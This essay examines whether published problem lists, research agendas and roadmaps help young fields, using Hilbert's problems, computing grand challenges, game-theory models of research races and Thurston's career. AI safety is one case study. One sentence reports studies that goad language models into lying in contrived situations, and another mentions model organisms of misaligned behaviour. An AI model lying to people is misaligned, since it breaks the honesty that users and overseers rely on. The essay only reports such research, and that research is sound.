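# When problem lists and roadmaps help or hinder a young research field

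## Lists, agendas and roadmaps, and how to tell whether one helped

Scientists who want to influence what their colleagues work on sometimes publish a list of their field's unsolved problems, or a roadmap of goals with a target year for each. The best-known list is the one the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900. Its centenary brought many imitations. *A top ten for science and society* (Crease, 2000) reported that such lists had become "all the rage". The magazine *Physics World* had published ten outstanding challenges in physics, and a group of theoretical physicists had drawn up ten questions on matters such as the lifetime of the proton. Professional bodies, funders and companies write such documents too. The writers usually hope to bring people to neglected questions and to stop a scattered field from working at cross purposes. Most of the evidence on whether the documents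 have these effects is historical.

### Three kinds of document

A *problem list* is a published set of open questions that its authors think a field should work on, with no dates attached. The Computing Research Association, a North American body, produced one with five entries at a conference in 2002. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) lists them as systems you can count on, a teacher for every learner, ubiquitous information systems, augmented cognition and conquering complexity.

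A *research agenda* is a list of problems with an argument for why they matter and how to approach them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote one as a companion to the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Each entry describes a problem, explains the motive for working on it, surveys current work, sketches what advanced work could look like, and rates the problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. The survey of current work on automated moral philosophy is the single word "Nothing". Most entries also include criticisms. One criticism in the entry on "honest AI", which means building models that only output what they hold to be true, is that current studies goad models into lying in contrived situations.

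A *roadmap* is a sequence of intermediate goals, usually dated, that leads to a stated end point. Phaal and Muller (2007) reduce it to three questions set against time: where do we want to go, where are we now, and how can we get there? The standard example is the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)* describes as a consensus among firms on the technical challenges of the next ten to fifteen years. Many people use the word more loosely. In *Science Roadmaps*, Robert Galvin (1998), who knew roadmaps from his time as chief executive of Motorola, urged the sciences to adopt them. He described a roadmap as an extended look at the future of a field, drawn from the knowledge and imagination of its leading figures. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2007), in *Creativity Support for Roadmapping*, call this perhaps the most widely accepted definition. But it mentions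 neither dates nor intermediate goals, so it would also cover many problem lists.

Real documents do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. In 2003 the Computing Research Association held a second conference, on trustworthy computing, and one of its four challenges was to eradicate denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a service offline) within a decade. That goal has a deadline but no intermediate steps. *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups agendas, open problems, project proposals and challenges together because they all define a problem, explain why it is interesting and hard, and give newcomers a place to start. That grouping is probably right for understanding how such documents recruit people, but the differences matter when judging them, since a roadmap can miss its dates and an agenda can rest on a bad argument, while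 a bare list gives critics much less to check.

### What makes a field young

The usual account of young fields comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He used the word *paradigm* for a past achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Researchers who share a paradigm also share rules and standards for their work. A *young field* is one whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards for judging results. Such a field is commonly called *pre-paradigmatic*, after Kuhn.

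Kuhn's best example is electricity. He writes that in the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the production of charge by friction as fundamental, and put off any systematic study of conduction. Another thought repulsion was as basic as attraction. A third pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of these people read each other's books, but they didn't agree on which facts a theory had to explain. This affected even what they wrote down. Almost none of the early reports mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical rather than electrical. Benjamin Franklin's theory changed this, and the most effective argument for it was its explanation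 of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Some time between 1740 and 1780, electricians became able to take the foundations of their field for granted, even though Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of a paradigm is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve, which is some of what people who write problem lists hope to do. In *Kuhn, Chapter 3*, a set of university course notes, the essential features of such a puzzle are an assurance that a solution exists and rules that limit what may count as one. People who write a list for a young field can't promise that its problems have solutions or that such rules exist.

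*Open Problems Create Paradigms* treats open problems as the main factor in creating a paradigm. One commenter in the discussion below it cautioned that merely stating such problems does not create the paradigm. Kuhn's account supports this caution, because the achievement comes first and the agreed problems follow. But he also says that a paradigm wins by outdoing its rivals on a few problems that practitioners have "come to recognize as acute". Rival schools can agree that a problem is acute while disagreeing about nearly everything else, and a list could make that agreement public. This would be useful if lists can in fact do it, but it is a smaller role than creating a paradigm.

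Kuhn's account rests on case histories that he called schematic. It describes a condition that some fields have been in, but does not prove that every field must grow out of it by the same route. Kuhn also set mathematics and astronomy apart as fields whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory. Hilbert was therefore addressing one of the oldest settled disciplines, and whatever his list did for mathematics may not carry over to a field with no settled standards.

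Researchers in *AI safety*, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, often describe their field in these terms. The central part of the field is *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, explains that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but have no generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. A 2025 review by Arb Research sorts the field's work by research agenda, and its compilers admit that it is too long to read. Standards of evidence are also unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, and finds that its scope and standards are still evolving. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety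 and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and because the sample was small, the confidence interval allows the true share of papers citing such a check to be as high as 27.8%.

There is also some evidence that AI safety is settling as a field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers building common infrastructure, including "model organisms", which are toy set-ups used to study misaligned behaviour the way biologists use fruit flies. The label "young" probably fits some parts of AI safety better than others.

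### What it means to help or to hinder

A list *helps* if researchers solve important problems sooner, or spread their effort better, than they would have without it. It *hinders* if it draws effort to the wrong problems, shuts out alternatives or entrenches a mistaken framing. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the list, so whether a problem was solved is not by itself evidence of whether the list helped. Twenty years after the 2003 computing conference, Richard DeMillo and Eugene Spafford published a retrospective. As Regli and colleagues summarise it, the retrospective concluded that the field had met none of the four challenges but had made considerable progress, with security now an integral part of computer systems. The list may deserve some credit for that, but two decades of attacks gave engineers ample reason to work on security whether or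 not they had heard of the conference.

One document can both help and hinder a field. Electricians who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, but the same belief made it hard for them to explain attraction and repulsion. Kuhn thought this narrow focus was essential because it pushes scientists to study part of nature in a depth they would otherwise never attempt, though he added that they often fail to see phenomena that don't fit the paradigm. A list also narrows attention, but without a past success to suggest that the attention is going to the right place.

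Speed is not always a benefit either. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), compared good open problems to a resource that people are mining in a non-renewable way. He wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a mass of AI-powered effort that solves it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. If Tao is right, a published problem can be solved quickly and leave the field worse off, but this is one participant's warning, and he does not measure how often it happens.

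Crease complained that the millennium lists rested on a cheerful assumption that society would pay for the answers, when the United States had already cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Where budgets are fixed, a list that wins money for its own problems takes it from other work. Historians will find it much harder to identify the projects that lost funding this way than the ones the list inspired.

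### The missing comparison

Nobody can rerun a field's history without its list, so the comparison that the definitions call for is nearly always missing. The most obvious risk is crediting a list for a solution that somebody would have found anyway. According to Kuhn, at least two investigators developed the Leyden jar independently in the early 1740s. If an academy had published a list in 1740 that included "find a way to store electricity", the list would now look farsighted, even though it would have made little or no difference. This risk is greater when a list's authors choose well. Experts tend to pick questions that look ready to be solved, so listed problems should be solved sooner than average even if no one reads the list.

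The best-known examples also give a biased picture, because people remember them for having succeeded. Regli and colleagues' history of grand challenges mentions the Longitude Act of 1714, the prize Charles Lindbergh won for flying the Atlantic, and the Apollo programme. The computing lists help correct that bias. Regli and colleagues consider progress on the 2002 list hard even to assess, since most of its challenges lack specificity and metrics and at least two have entirely subjective objectives. A fair estimate of how often lists work would start from every list a field published in some period, including the now obscure ones from around 2000.

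Citations are weak evidence that a list influenced research. A researcher who has already planned a project can cite a well-known list to show that the topic matters, without knowing the list well. Regli and colleagues, for example, credit Hilbert with 27 problems, four more than he published. Influence is also hard to judge when a list's authors work in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a synthesis of its authors' views, made by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. If the people who write a list are largely the people who will do the work, later papers on its problems may only show that they carried on with their plans. Credit given in hindsight can also get the chronology wrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) names interpretability among the lines of work that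 emerged from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda of five problems, but Barez and colleagues trace interpretability back through network visualisations of 2014 to work of the 1980s.

### Ranking the evidence

Before-and-after studies are the strongest evidence that a list changed what researchers did. They measure something, such as the number of papers on a problem or the time to a solution, before and after the list was published. In a growing field, the number of papers would have risen anyway, so a good study also tracks similar problems that the list left out. Navaie's count could become the first half of a before-and-after study of research norms. He registered the method in advance and plans to extend the count to at least thirty papers with a second coder. Someone could repeat it after the field adopted new standards to see whether practice had changed, though the repeat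 would not show why.

Historians can sometimes use letters, minutes and grant files to establish that a particular person took up a problem because of a list, which counting papers cannot do. But historians mostly write about episodes that turned out to matter, so their cases are not representative.

Participants' testimony is weaker evidence, because people recall their reasons selectively and those who wrote a list have a stake in its reputation. Testimony that goes against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. That is one reason to take the computing retrospective seriously, since it drew on the recollections of people who had attended the 2003 conference and still reached an unflattering conclusion.

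Formal models do not fit on this scale because they provide no evidence about whether any actual list worked. They describe mathematically how researchers choose among problems for stated rewards. Such a model can prove that a published list would coordinate researchers if the model's assumptions hold, and it is often the clearest way to see how a list could work.

### Four conditions to test

Four conditions might explain why some lists help and others do not.

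- The problems are *well-posed*: competent researchers would agree whether a proposed answer solves them. (Mathematicians also use the term in a narrower technical sense.)
- The list has a *stable target*, a goal whose meaning and measure stay the same for as long as the work takes.
- It has *buy-in*, the willingness of researchers and funders to act on it, as distinct from signing or citing it.
- It has a *revision mechanism*, an agreed way to correct, add, close and drop problems.

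Each has some initial support. The vagueness of the 2002 computing list supports the case for well-posed problems. Regli and colleagues report the retrospective's reasons why the 2003 challenges went unmet. One reason was that the people who set them had underestimated the pace of technological change and the abilities of attackers, which suggests that the target moved. Crease's complaint about money concerns buy-in from people outside the field. As for revision, Kuhn held that ordinary science relaxes its restrictions once a paradigm stops working, but a list has no such safeguard unless someone builds one in.

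All four conditions remain hypotheses. They were drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they cannot be tested on those same cases. A list that clearly helped while its target kept changing would count against the need for stability, and a precise, well-funded list that produced nothing would show that precision and money are not enough. The conditions may also conflict, because every revision risks changing a target that someone has spent years working towards.

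## How a published problem draws researchers together

A problem list changes a field only if it leads someone to switch from one piece of work to another. Switching is risky. The researcher may make no progress on the new problem, solve it and find that nobody cares, or be beaten to the solution by a better-equipped colleague. Publishing a problem can reduce some of these risks, but it can also attract more competitors.

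### What a problem statement gives its readers

The LessWrong post *Open Problems Create Paradigms* lists four functions of an open problem. One is to define the problem clearly enough that anyone who understands the explanation could recognise a solution. This is hard in a young field. The post's example is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. According to the post, if fifty researchers judged a proposed solution to one of its problems, they would probably disagree about whether it was a solution at all.

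An open problem also provides context about why a solution would be valuable, why nobody has one yet and what it might look like. This context and the problem's definition constrain each other. For example, if solving a slightly different problem would not clearly bring the same benefit, that is an argument for the chosen wording.

A good problem statement also gives newcomers a starting point, because it shows which existing techniques to learn and explains where and why they fall short. Finally, an open problem offers status as a reward, because people who know that the problem is important and difficult will admire whoever solves it.

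The author predicts that someone with a good set of problems, good writing skills and a wide readership could create a field from nothing this way, but the post doesn't test this. The post is most useful as a list of ways a problem statement might fail to attract anyone.

### Why status needs common knowledge

The post argues that importance and difficulty create status only when they are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about them, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose forty researchers each privately think the same problem is the most important in their field. Any of them might still hesitate to spend three years on it, because a solver's reputation depends on the other thirty-nine, whose opinions they haven't heard. If a respected colleague then reads the problem out at the field's main conference, the audience learns that a solution would have an audience, even though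 they may learn nothing new about the problem itself. A list can therefore affect experts who already knew everything on it. A funder who circulates the same list privately should expect a smaller effect.

By the same reasoning, the author warns that problems that are easy to explain reach more people and so earn more status than their value warrants, while valuable problems that take a long explanation earn less. This bias and streetlighting, the separate tendency to choose problems because they are tractable, could easily reinforce each other. As a remedy, the author suggests a shared framework for identifying important problems and recognising solutions, which people could understand without understanding each problem. The framework would help only as far as people trusted it, and a crude one would introduce its own biases.

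### A model of who joins

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) uses game theory to study how many people a problem ought to attract. The model begins when a problem's existence and importance become common knowledge. Each scientist then decides whether to leave their everyday research and join the race. The first to solve the problem receives a reward V, and the others receive nothing.

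Scientists differ in *scientific capital*, written h, which covers ability as well as money, equipment and contacts. If H is the total capital of everyone who joins and d is the difficulty of the problem, the expected time to a solution is d/H, and a scientist with capital h has a chance h/H of finishing first. Joining has two costs. One is an entry cost F, the time and money it takes to master the techniques or equip a laboratory. The other is the ordinary research that the scientist gives up, at a rate of x per unit of capital per unit of time. The expected payoff from joining is therefore

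V·h/H − h·x·d/H − F

which simplifies to (V − x·d)·h/H − F. In other words, the scientists who join divide a fixed sum, V − x·d, in proportion to their capital, and each of them pays the entry cost. Those who stay out get zero.

Bergstrom and colleagues illustrate this with three specialists in ancient languages who might decode symbols found in a cave. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. The reward is 20, the difficulty 5, the opportunity cost 1 and the entry cost 4, so the sum to divide is 15. If Alice and Bob join, Alice expects 10 − 4 = 6 and Bob expects 5 − 4 = 1. If Carol joined too, her share would be 4/19 of the 15, or 3.16, and after the entry cost she would be 0.84 worse off than if she had not joined.

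Alice and Carol would also be a stable pair, because Bob would lose 0.05 by joining them. Bergstrom and colleagues think Alice and Bob are the more likely pair, because Carol would lose far more than Bob by joining mistakenly. They also prove more generally that when scientists differ in capital, the most plausible stable outcome is that those with the most capital join and the rest stay out. This result is discouraging for a young field that hopes to recruit newcomers.

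A list that offers good starting points can change this result by lowering the entry cost. The table extends the example by simple arithmetic to an entry cost of 3, a case Bergstrom and colleagues do not discuss.

| Entry cost | Who works on the problem | Expected time to solution | Alice | Bob | Carol | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Alice and Bob | 0.33 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 7 |
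| 4 | All three | 0.26 | 3.89 | −0.05 | −0.84 | 3 |
| 3 | Alice and Bob | 0.33 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | All three | 0.26 | 4.89 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 6 |

Once the list makes entry easier, Carol joins because she gains 0.16 by doing so, and the expected time to a solution falls from 0.33 to 0.26. But the three researchers' combined payoff is 6, compared with 9 if only Alice and Bob had worked on the problem with the list, and 7 for the two of them before the list. Most of Carol's expected winnings come from reducing the others' chances of winning, and her entry adds to the group's total effort. A list can therefore speed up a solution while wasting researchers' effort.

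Whether Carol's entry is wasteful for society depends on how much society values speed. The total opportunity cost is the same with two researchers as with three, because three finish sooner, so the only extra cost is her entry fee of 3. The solution arrives about 0.07 units of time earlier. If society's costs match the researchers' and we ignore discounting, her entry is worthwhile when a solution is worth more than about 43 per unit of time. A vaccine in an epidemic might be worth that much, but learning the meaning of some cave symbols probably isn't.

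A problem may also attract too few people. In this example, nobody enters, not even Alice, if the reward V falls below 9, however valuable a solution would be to society. Important problems that are hard to explain face this danger. A list could help by raising V, but status rewards also attract crowds. Raising V from 20 to 24, with the entry cost still 4, is just enough to bring Carol in, and her entry cost cancels out the entire increase.

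### When sharing progress slows a solution

Lists often break a large problem into steps and invite people to publish each step as they complete it. This lets everyone start on the next step as soon as somebody finishes the last one, but Bergstrom and colleagues show that it can backfire when researchers are free to leave between steps.

In a hypothetical example, two microbiologists, Daniela with capital of 10 and Elton with 6, want to know how a bacterium of wild songbirds came to infect farmed ducks and geese. The first step, sequencing genomes, carries a reward of 60. The second, working out the biochemical mechanism, carries a reward of 30 and an entry cost of 6. Each step has a difficulty of 15. If they can publish the sequencing separately, both take part in it. But Elton's expected share of the second reward is only 5.63, less than the entry cost, so he leaves and Daniela has to finish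 alone. If only a full solution counted, Elton would have to complete both steps to earn anything, and the combined reward would be enough to keep him in.

In the model, the expected time to a full solution is 2.44 with sharing and 2.31 without it. Sharing's small disadvantage disappears if a list makes the second step easier to enter. With an entry cost of 5, Elton stays for both steps, and sharing brings the expected time down to 1.88. In this example, then, people writing a list have little reason to discourage early publication but good reason to make the later, less glamorous steps accessible.

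Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that sharing leaves society worse off, with welfare of 51.03 compared with 55.28 without it. Those figures are hard to reproduce. Discounting benefits and costs at their stated rate, and counting every entrant's fixed costs, gives about 54 with sharing and 45 without, because the extra time and entry costs when Elton joins outweigh the small gain in speed. Their example is better evidence that sharing can slow a solution than that it leaves society worse off. They cite some outside support for the effect on entry from a field experiment in computational biology by Boudreau and Lakhani, in which more people took part when the rules did not require them to disclose partial results.

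The model omits several things that matter for problem lists. It covers only one problem, while a list usually offers several, and Bergstrom and colleagues leave the choice among competing problems for later work. It also assumes that everyone knows how hard the problem is and how much capital everyone else has. In a young field nobody knows either, and people may join or stay out because they have misjudged the competition. The model adds researchers' speeds together, which overstates how useful a crowd is when everyone tries the same approach. It also leaves out the lower-quality work that scientific races can produce.

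### How much it takes to change a scientist's direction

These examples depend mainly on how hard it is for researchers to enter a new topic, and the best measurement of that difficulty comes from biomedicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offers money for particular topics. The agency runs very large open competitions in which scientists propose their own ideas. It also issues *requests for applications*, which set money aside for topics chosen by its staff and so are close to problem-list entries with funding. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, explained that his institute used them partly to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

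To measure how similar each request was to each scientist's existing work, Myers used an algorithm developed to find related articles in a medical database. It scores two texts as similar when they share many topics, and gives rare topics more weight. He compared the requests with the earlier publications of roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave 20.2 million scientist-request pairs. He then estimated how the chance of an application depended on the money offered and the similarity, allowing for how many competitors each scientist would expect.

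The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given request was about 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the model, a rise of one standard deviation in the money on offer added about 4 in 10,000 to that chance, while the same rise in a scientist's similarity to the topic added about 17.5 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. Few scientists applied unless they were already very close to the topic.

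Myers concludes that scientists want about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a short distance in Myers's example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and has three possible next projects: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Each project is about one standard deviation from the next.

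If scientists need this much money to take such small steps, an unfunded list will mostly attract people already working close to its problems. This also complicates the prediction that the strongest scientists join, because Bergstrom and colleagues give everyone the same entry cost, while Myers's results suggest that it varies with distance from the problem. Suppose Carol already works close to the problem and has an entry cost of 3, while Alice and Bob each have an entry cost of 4. Carol now joins, Bob drops out because his share no longer covers his costs, and the expected time to a solution rises to 0.36. A list that makes entry easier only for people working nearby can therefore replace a stronger researcher with a weaker one.

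Myers's estimate may not apply to other fields. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a theorist who changes topic has no laboratory to rebuild. NIH staff told him that they use requests to fill gaps in their portfolio. If scientists avoid those topics for other reasons, some of the reluctance attributed to distance has another cause. Pressure from Congress tends to favour diseases with good scientific prospects, which may bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The method also requires earlier publications, so it can't measure how graduate students choose a first topic. They have the least to give up, and a list may sway them more easily than anyone else.

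Scientists have reason to be cautious about changing research topics. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reports an analysis of more than 25 million papers over 45 years, in which the impact of new research fell steeply as researchers moved further from their previous work. Even the extreme interest in Covid-19 did not make up for the lost citations. Citations are a poor measure of value to society, and a newcomer's useful paper may go uncited because established researchers don't know the newcomer. But researchers deciding whether to move will still care about citations.

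Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue it. This is encouraging for funders who publish topics with money attached, but it is only weak evidence about lists without funding.

### How one mathematician emptied a field and filled another

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston describes two episodes from his career that bear on how hard a field is to enter and what researchers gain by entering it. He began with foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers that fit neatly together. According to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), he published his first paper on them in 1972 and three more, with a series of breakthrough results, in 1974. Several groups of mathematicians had been focusing on the subject, but Thurston writes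 that a "dramatic evacuation" began within a couple of years of his early theorems. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because he was cleaning the subject out, and graduate students stopped studying it.

Thurston does not think the subject was exhausted, because interesting questions remained that people could probably have approached. He blames the barrier to entry and the lack of credit for anyone else. The background was not standardised, and he wrote his papers in a formidable style that assumed readers already knew this background, so newcomers struggled to learn the proofs of the main theorems. He had also assumed that people wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn recognition for their own theorems.

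The Bergstrom model reproduces part of this. If Alice's capital in the first example were 14 instead of 10, Bob would expect to lose 0.05 by joining and would stay out. With Alice working alone, the expected time to a solution would be 0.36, longer than the 0.33 when she had less capital but Bob joined her. Thurston likewise believed that important developments in neighbouring areas would have come much sooner if mathematicians had kept working on foliations.

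Beliefs about the field seem to have mattered as much as its state. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) recounts that the introduction to Thurston's 1976 paper, which supposedly killed the field, called for further work, especially using his predecessors' geometrical methods. The invitation had little effect once word had spread that everyone was leaving. A widespread belief can discourage work on a problem even when the belief is false. More recent work supports Thurston's view that plenty remained to do. Gaël Meigniez found unexpected new foliations in higher dimensions, which show that a well-known three-dimensional theorem from 1965 cannot be extended to those dimensions.

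Thurston also describes a motive missing from the model: most mathematicians, he writes, don't like to be lonely, and they struggle to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who are excited too. In the model, each additional entrant makes the problem less attractive to the rest, but if Thurston is right, the first few can make it more attractive. A neglected problem might then stay neglected because everyone is waiting for others to join, and a list could help by bringing several people to it at the same time.

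He took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional spaces called 3-manifolds. He conjectured that all of them have a certain geometric structure, and proved this for a large class. The conjecture was an ambitious open problem, but it did not immediately attract many researchers. It went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists needed some time to understand what it meant and why it mattered.

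So Thurston put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent out course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. A workshop in 1980 brought together mathematicians from several subfields. He could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour's lecture for analysts, and the reverse was true for other parts. He was also deliberately slow to publish everything he could prove, which left credit for others to earn. Other people found their own proofs of his theorem and developed useful concepts along the way. In the early 1990s, he reported that the area was thriving.

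Thurston thought that mathematicians' emphasis on credit for theorems held mathematics back. This credit system is a working example of the shared framework that *Open Problems Create Paradigms* favours, since people can count theorems without following the proofs. But it gives little reward for explaining ideas, writing notes or building up the background that newcomers need. A problem list that honours only the final solver could discourage the work that makes its problems approachable.

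All this is one person's recollection of two subjects, which may have differed in ways unrelated to how he presented them. His account of foliations is the stronger evidence because it goes against his own interest. His later approach may also be hard to copy. By his own account, he was in a position not to feel a strong need for more credit, but a graduate student who held back a proof to leave room for others would risk their career.

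## How precisely a problem has to be stated

In his printed 1900 address, *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert described what he thought made a good problem before presenting his own. It should be clear, because "what is clear and easily comprehended attracts, the complicated repels us", and difficult enough to entice people but not completely inaccessible, "lest it mock at our efforts". These are mostly tests of whether a problem will attract anyone. Experts can still disagree about whether an easily understood problem has been solved, and Hilbert addressed that separately. He wanted solutions to follow in a finite number of steps from exactly formulated assumptions, and he accepted that a proof of impossibility fully settles a problem.

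Hilbert's twenty-three problems vary widely in how well they meet these standards. This makes them useful to compare, since one author put them all to the same audience, although they also differ in subject and difficulty.

### Four problems from one list

Hilbert's third problem is about cutting up solids. One can cut any polygon into pieces and rearrange them into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert suspected that this fails in three dimensions, and he asked for two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular faces) of equal base and height that nobody could cut into matching pieces. His student Max Dehn proved the main result within the year. Dehn calculated a quantity from the lengths of a solid's edges and the angles between its faces. This quantity stays the same however one cuts and reassembles the solid, so two solids with different values cannot consist of the same pieces.

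Nobody disputed that Dehn had solved Hilbert's third problem. But Ludwik Birkenmajer had already solved an equivalent problem for a competition in Kraków in the 1880s and never published his answer, so hardly anyone knew in 1900 that the problem had been solved. Dehn's solution also left plenty to do. Jean-Pierre Sydler proved the converse only in 1965, showing that solids with the same volume and Dehn invariant can always be cut into matching pieces.

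In his fourth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to construct and study the geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points. He did not specify which properties such a geometry must have, or what would count as a complete description of them. Hilbert's student Georg Hamel gave an answer within a few years, and Aleksei Pogorelov gave a different one in the 1970s. Each solved a version of the problem with its own assumptions. Mathematicians often call the original too vague to have a solution, but they have still proved theorems about it.

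Hilbert admitted that his twenty-third problem was a programme. He wanted more people to work on the calculus of variations, the study of curves and functions that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Earlier in his lecture, he had cited a classic example from that subject, Johann Bernoulli's problem of finding the line of quickest descent. Bernoulli's problem has an answer, but nobody could say when a whole branch of mathematics was fully developed. The subject flourished in the following century, but physicists and engineers needed it anyway, so its growth is little evidence that Hilbert's appeal worked.

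Hilbert's second problem, posed in 1900, asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, but he did not settle which methods the proof could use. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, can prove its own consistency. Some mathematicians regard this as a negative answer to Hilbert's problem. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of the standard axioms for whole numbers by using a principle that goes beyond those axioms, and others regard this as a positive answer. Mathematicians accept both theorems but disagree about which methods the problem allowed. Hilbert had also been thinking of axioms for the real numbers, which Gentzen's proof does not cover.

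### The tenth problem

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² − 3y² = 2 has none, because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Hilbert asked for a single process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

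Half of this is easy, because trying every combination of whole numbers in order of size will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the search runs forever, and the searcher never learns from it that there is no solution.

Hilbert's wording was precise enough for a positive answer, because other mathematicians could have checked whether a proposed process worked and why. A negative answer required a proof that no possible process would work, and in 1900 nobody had a definition of "process" that would allow such a proof.

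Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions of a step-by-step process in 1936. Turing's definition used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. The two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. No one can prove that they capture the everyday idea of a process, because that idea is not a mathematical object. Mathematicians accept them because separate attempts at a definition kept producing equivalent ones and nobody has found a convincing counterexample.

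With a definition available, mathematicians could try to prove that no process of the kind Hilbert wanted exists. Turing's work implies that a machine can list the members of some sets of whole numbers, one after another, even though no machine can always decide whether a given number belongs. Diophantine equations also define sets. For example, a − x² = 0 has a whole-number solution only when a is a perfect square, so it defines the set of perfect squares. A machine can list any set defined in this way by searching for solutions. Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured the converse, that every set a machine can list is defined by some Diophantine equation. If he was right, one of those equations would define an undecidable set. A process of the kind Hilbert wanted would decide that set, so no such process could exist.

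By 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had proved the conjecture for equations in which unknowns can also appear as exponents. To remove the exponents, they needed an ordinary polynomial equation in which one unknown grows roughly exponentially with another. Yuri Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers to find one in 1970, which completed the proof that the answer is negative.

There is fairly good evidence that Hilbert's list drew people to his tenth problem. Davis traced his interest to a remark by his teacher Emil Post that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Robinson recalled wishing each year, as she blew out her birthday candles, that someone would solve it. The list deserves less credit for the definition of an algorithm, because Church and Turing were working on a different question. They were asking whether a process could decide which statements of logic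 are provable, a question Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had publicised in 1928.

An imprecise problem can be productive if someone finds a more precise version and the community agrees to adopt it. Mathematicians did this for Hilbert's tenth problem. For his second and fourth, they have several more precise versions but don't agree on which one he meant. Agreement on the tenth depended on firm shared standards of proof, which a young field by definition lacks. If a young field publishes a vague problem, several groups may each solve a different precise version and claim to have solved the original.

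### A prize with an official wording

The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, left much less open when it offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000. *The Millennium Prize Problems*, by Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, contains an official description of each problem and the rules of the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) considers a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute alone decides whether a solution has been generally accepted, and it does not explain its decisions. Even though the descriptions fix what has to be proved, the rules still rely on the community to judge whether a proof succeeds.

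One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. To give solvers "reasonable leeway", the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) accepts a proof of any one of four statements.

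| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extends forever | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth |
| B | Repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | Extends forever | Smooth force allowed | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth |
| D | Repeats in every direction | Smooth force allowed | The same as C |

A and C could both be true, because a fluid might always stay smooth when left alone but break down under a carefully chosen force. In principle, one team could satisfy the official wording by proving A and another by proving C.

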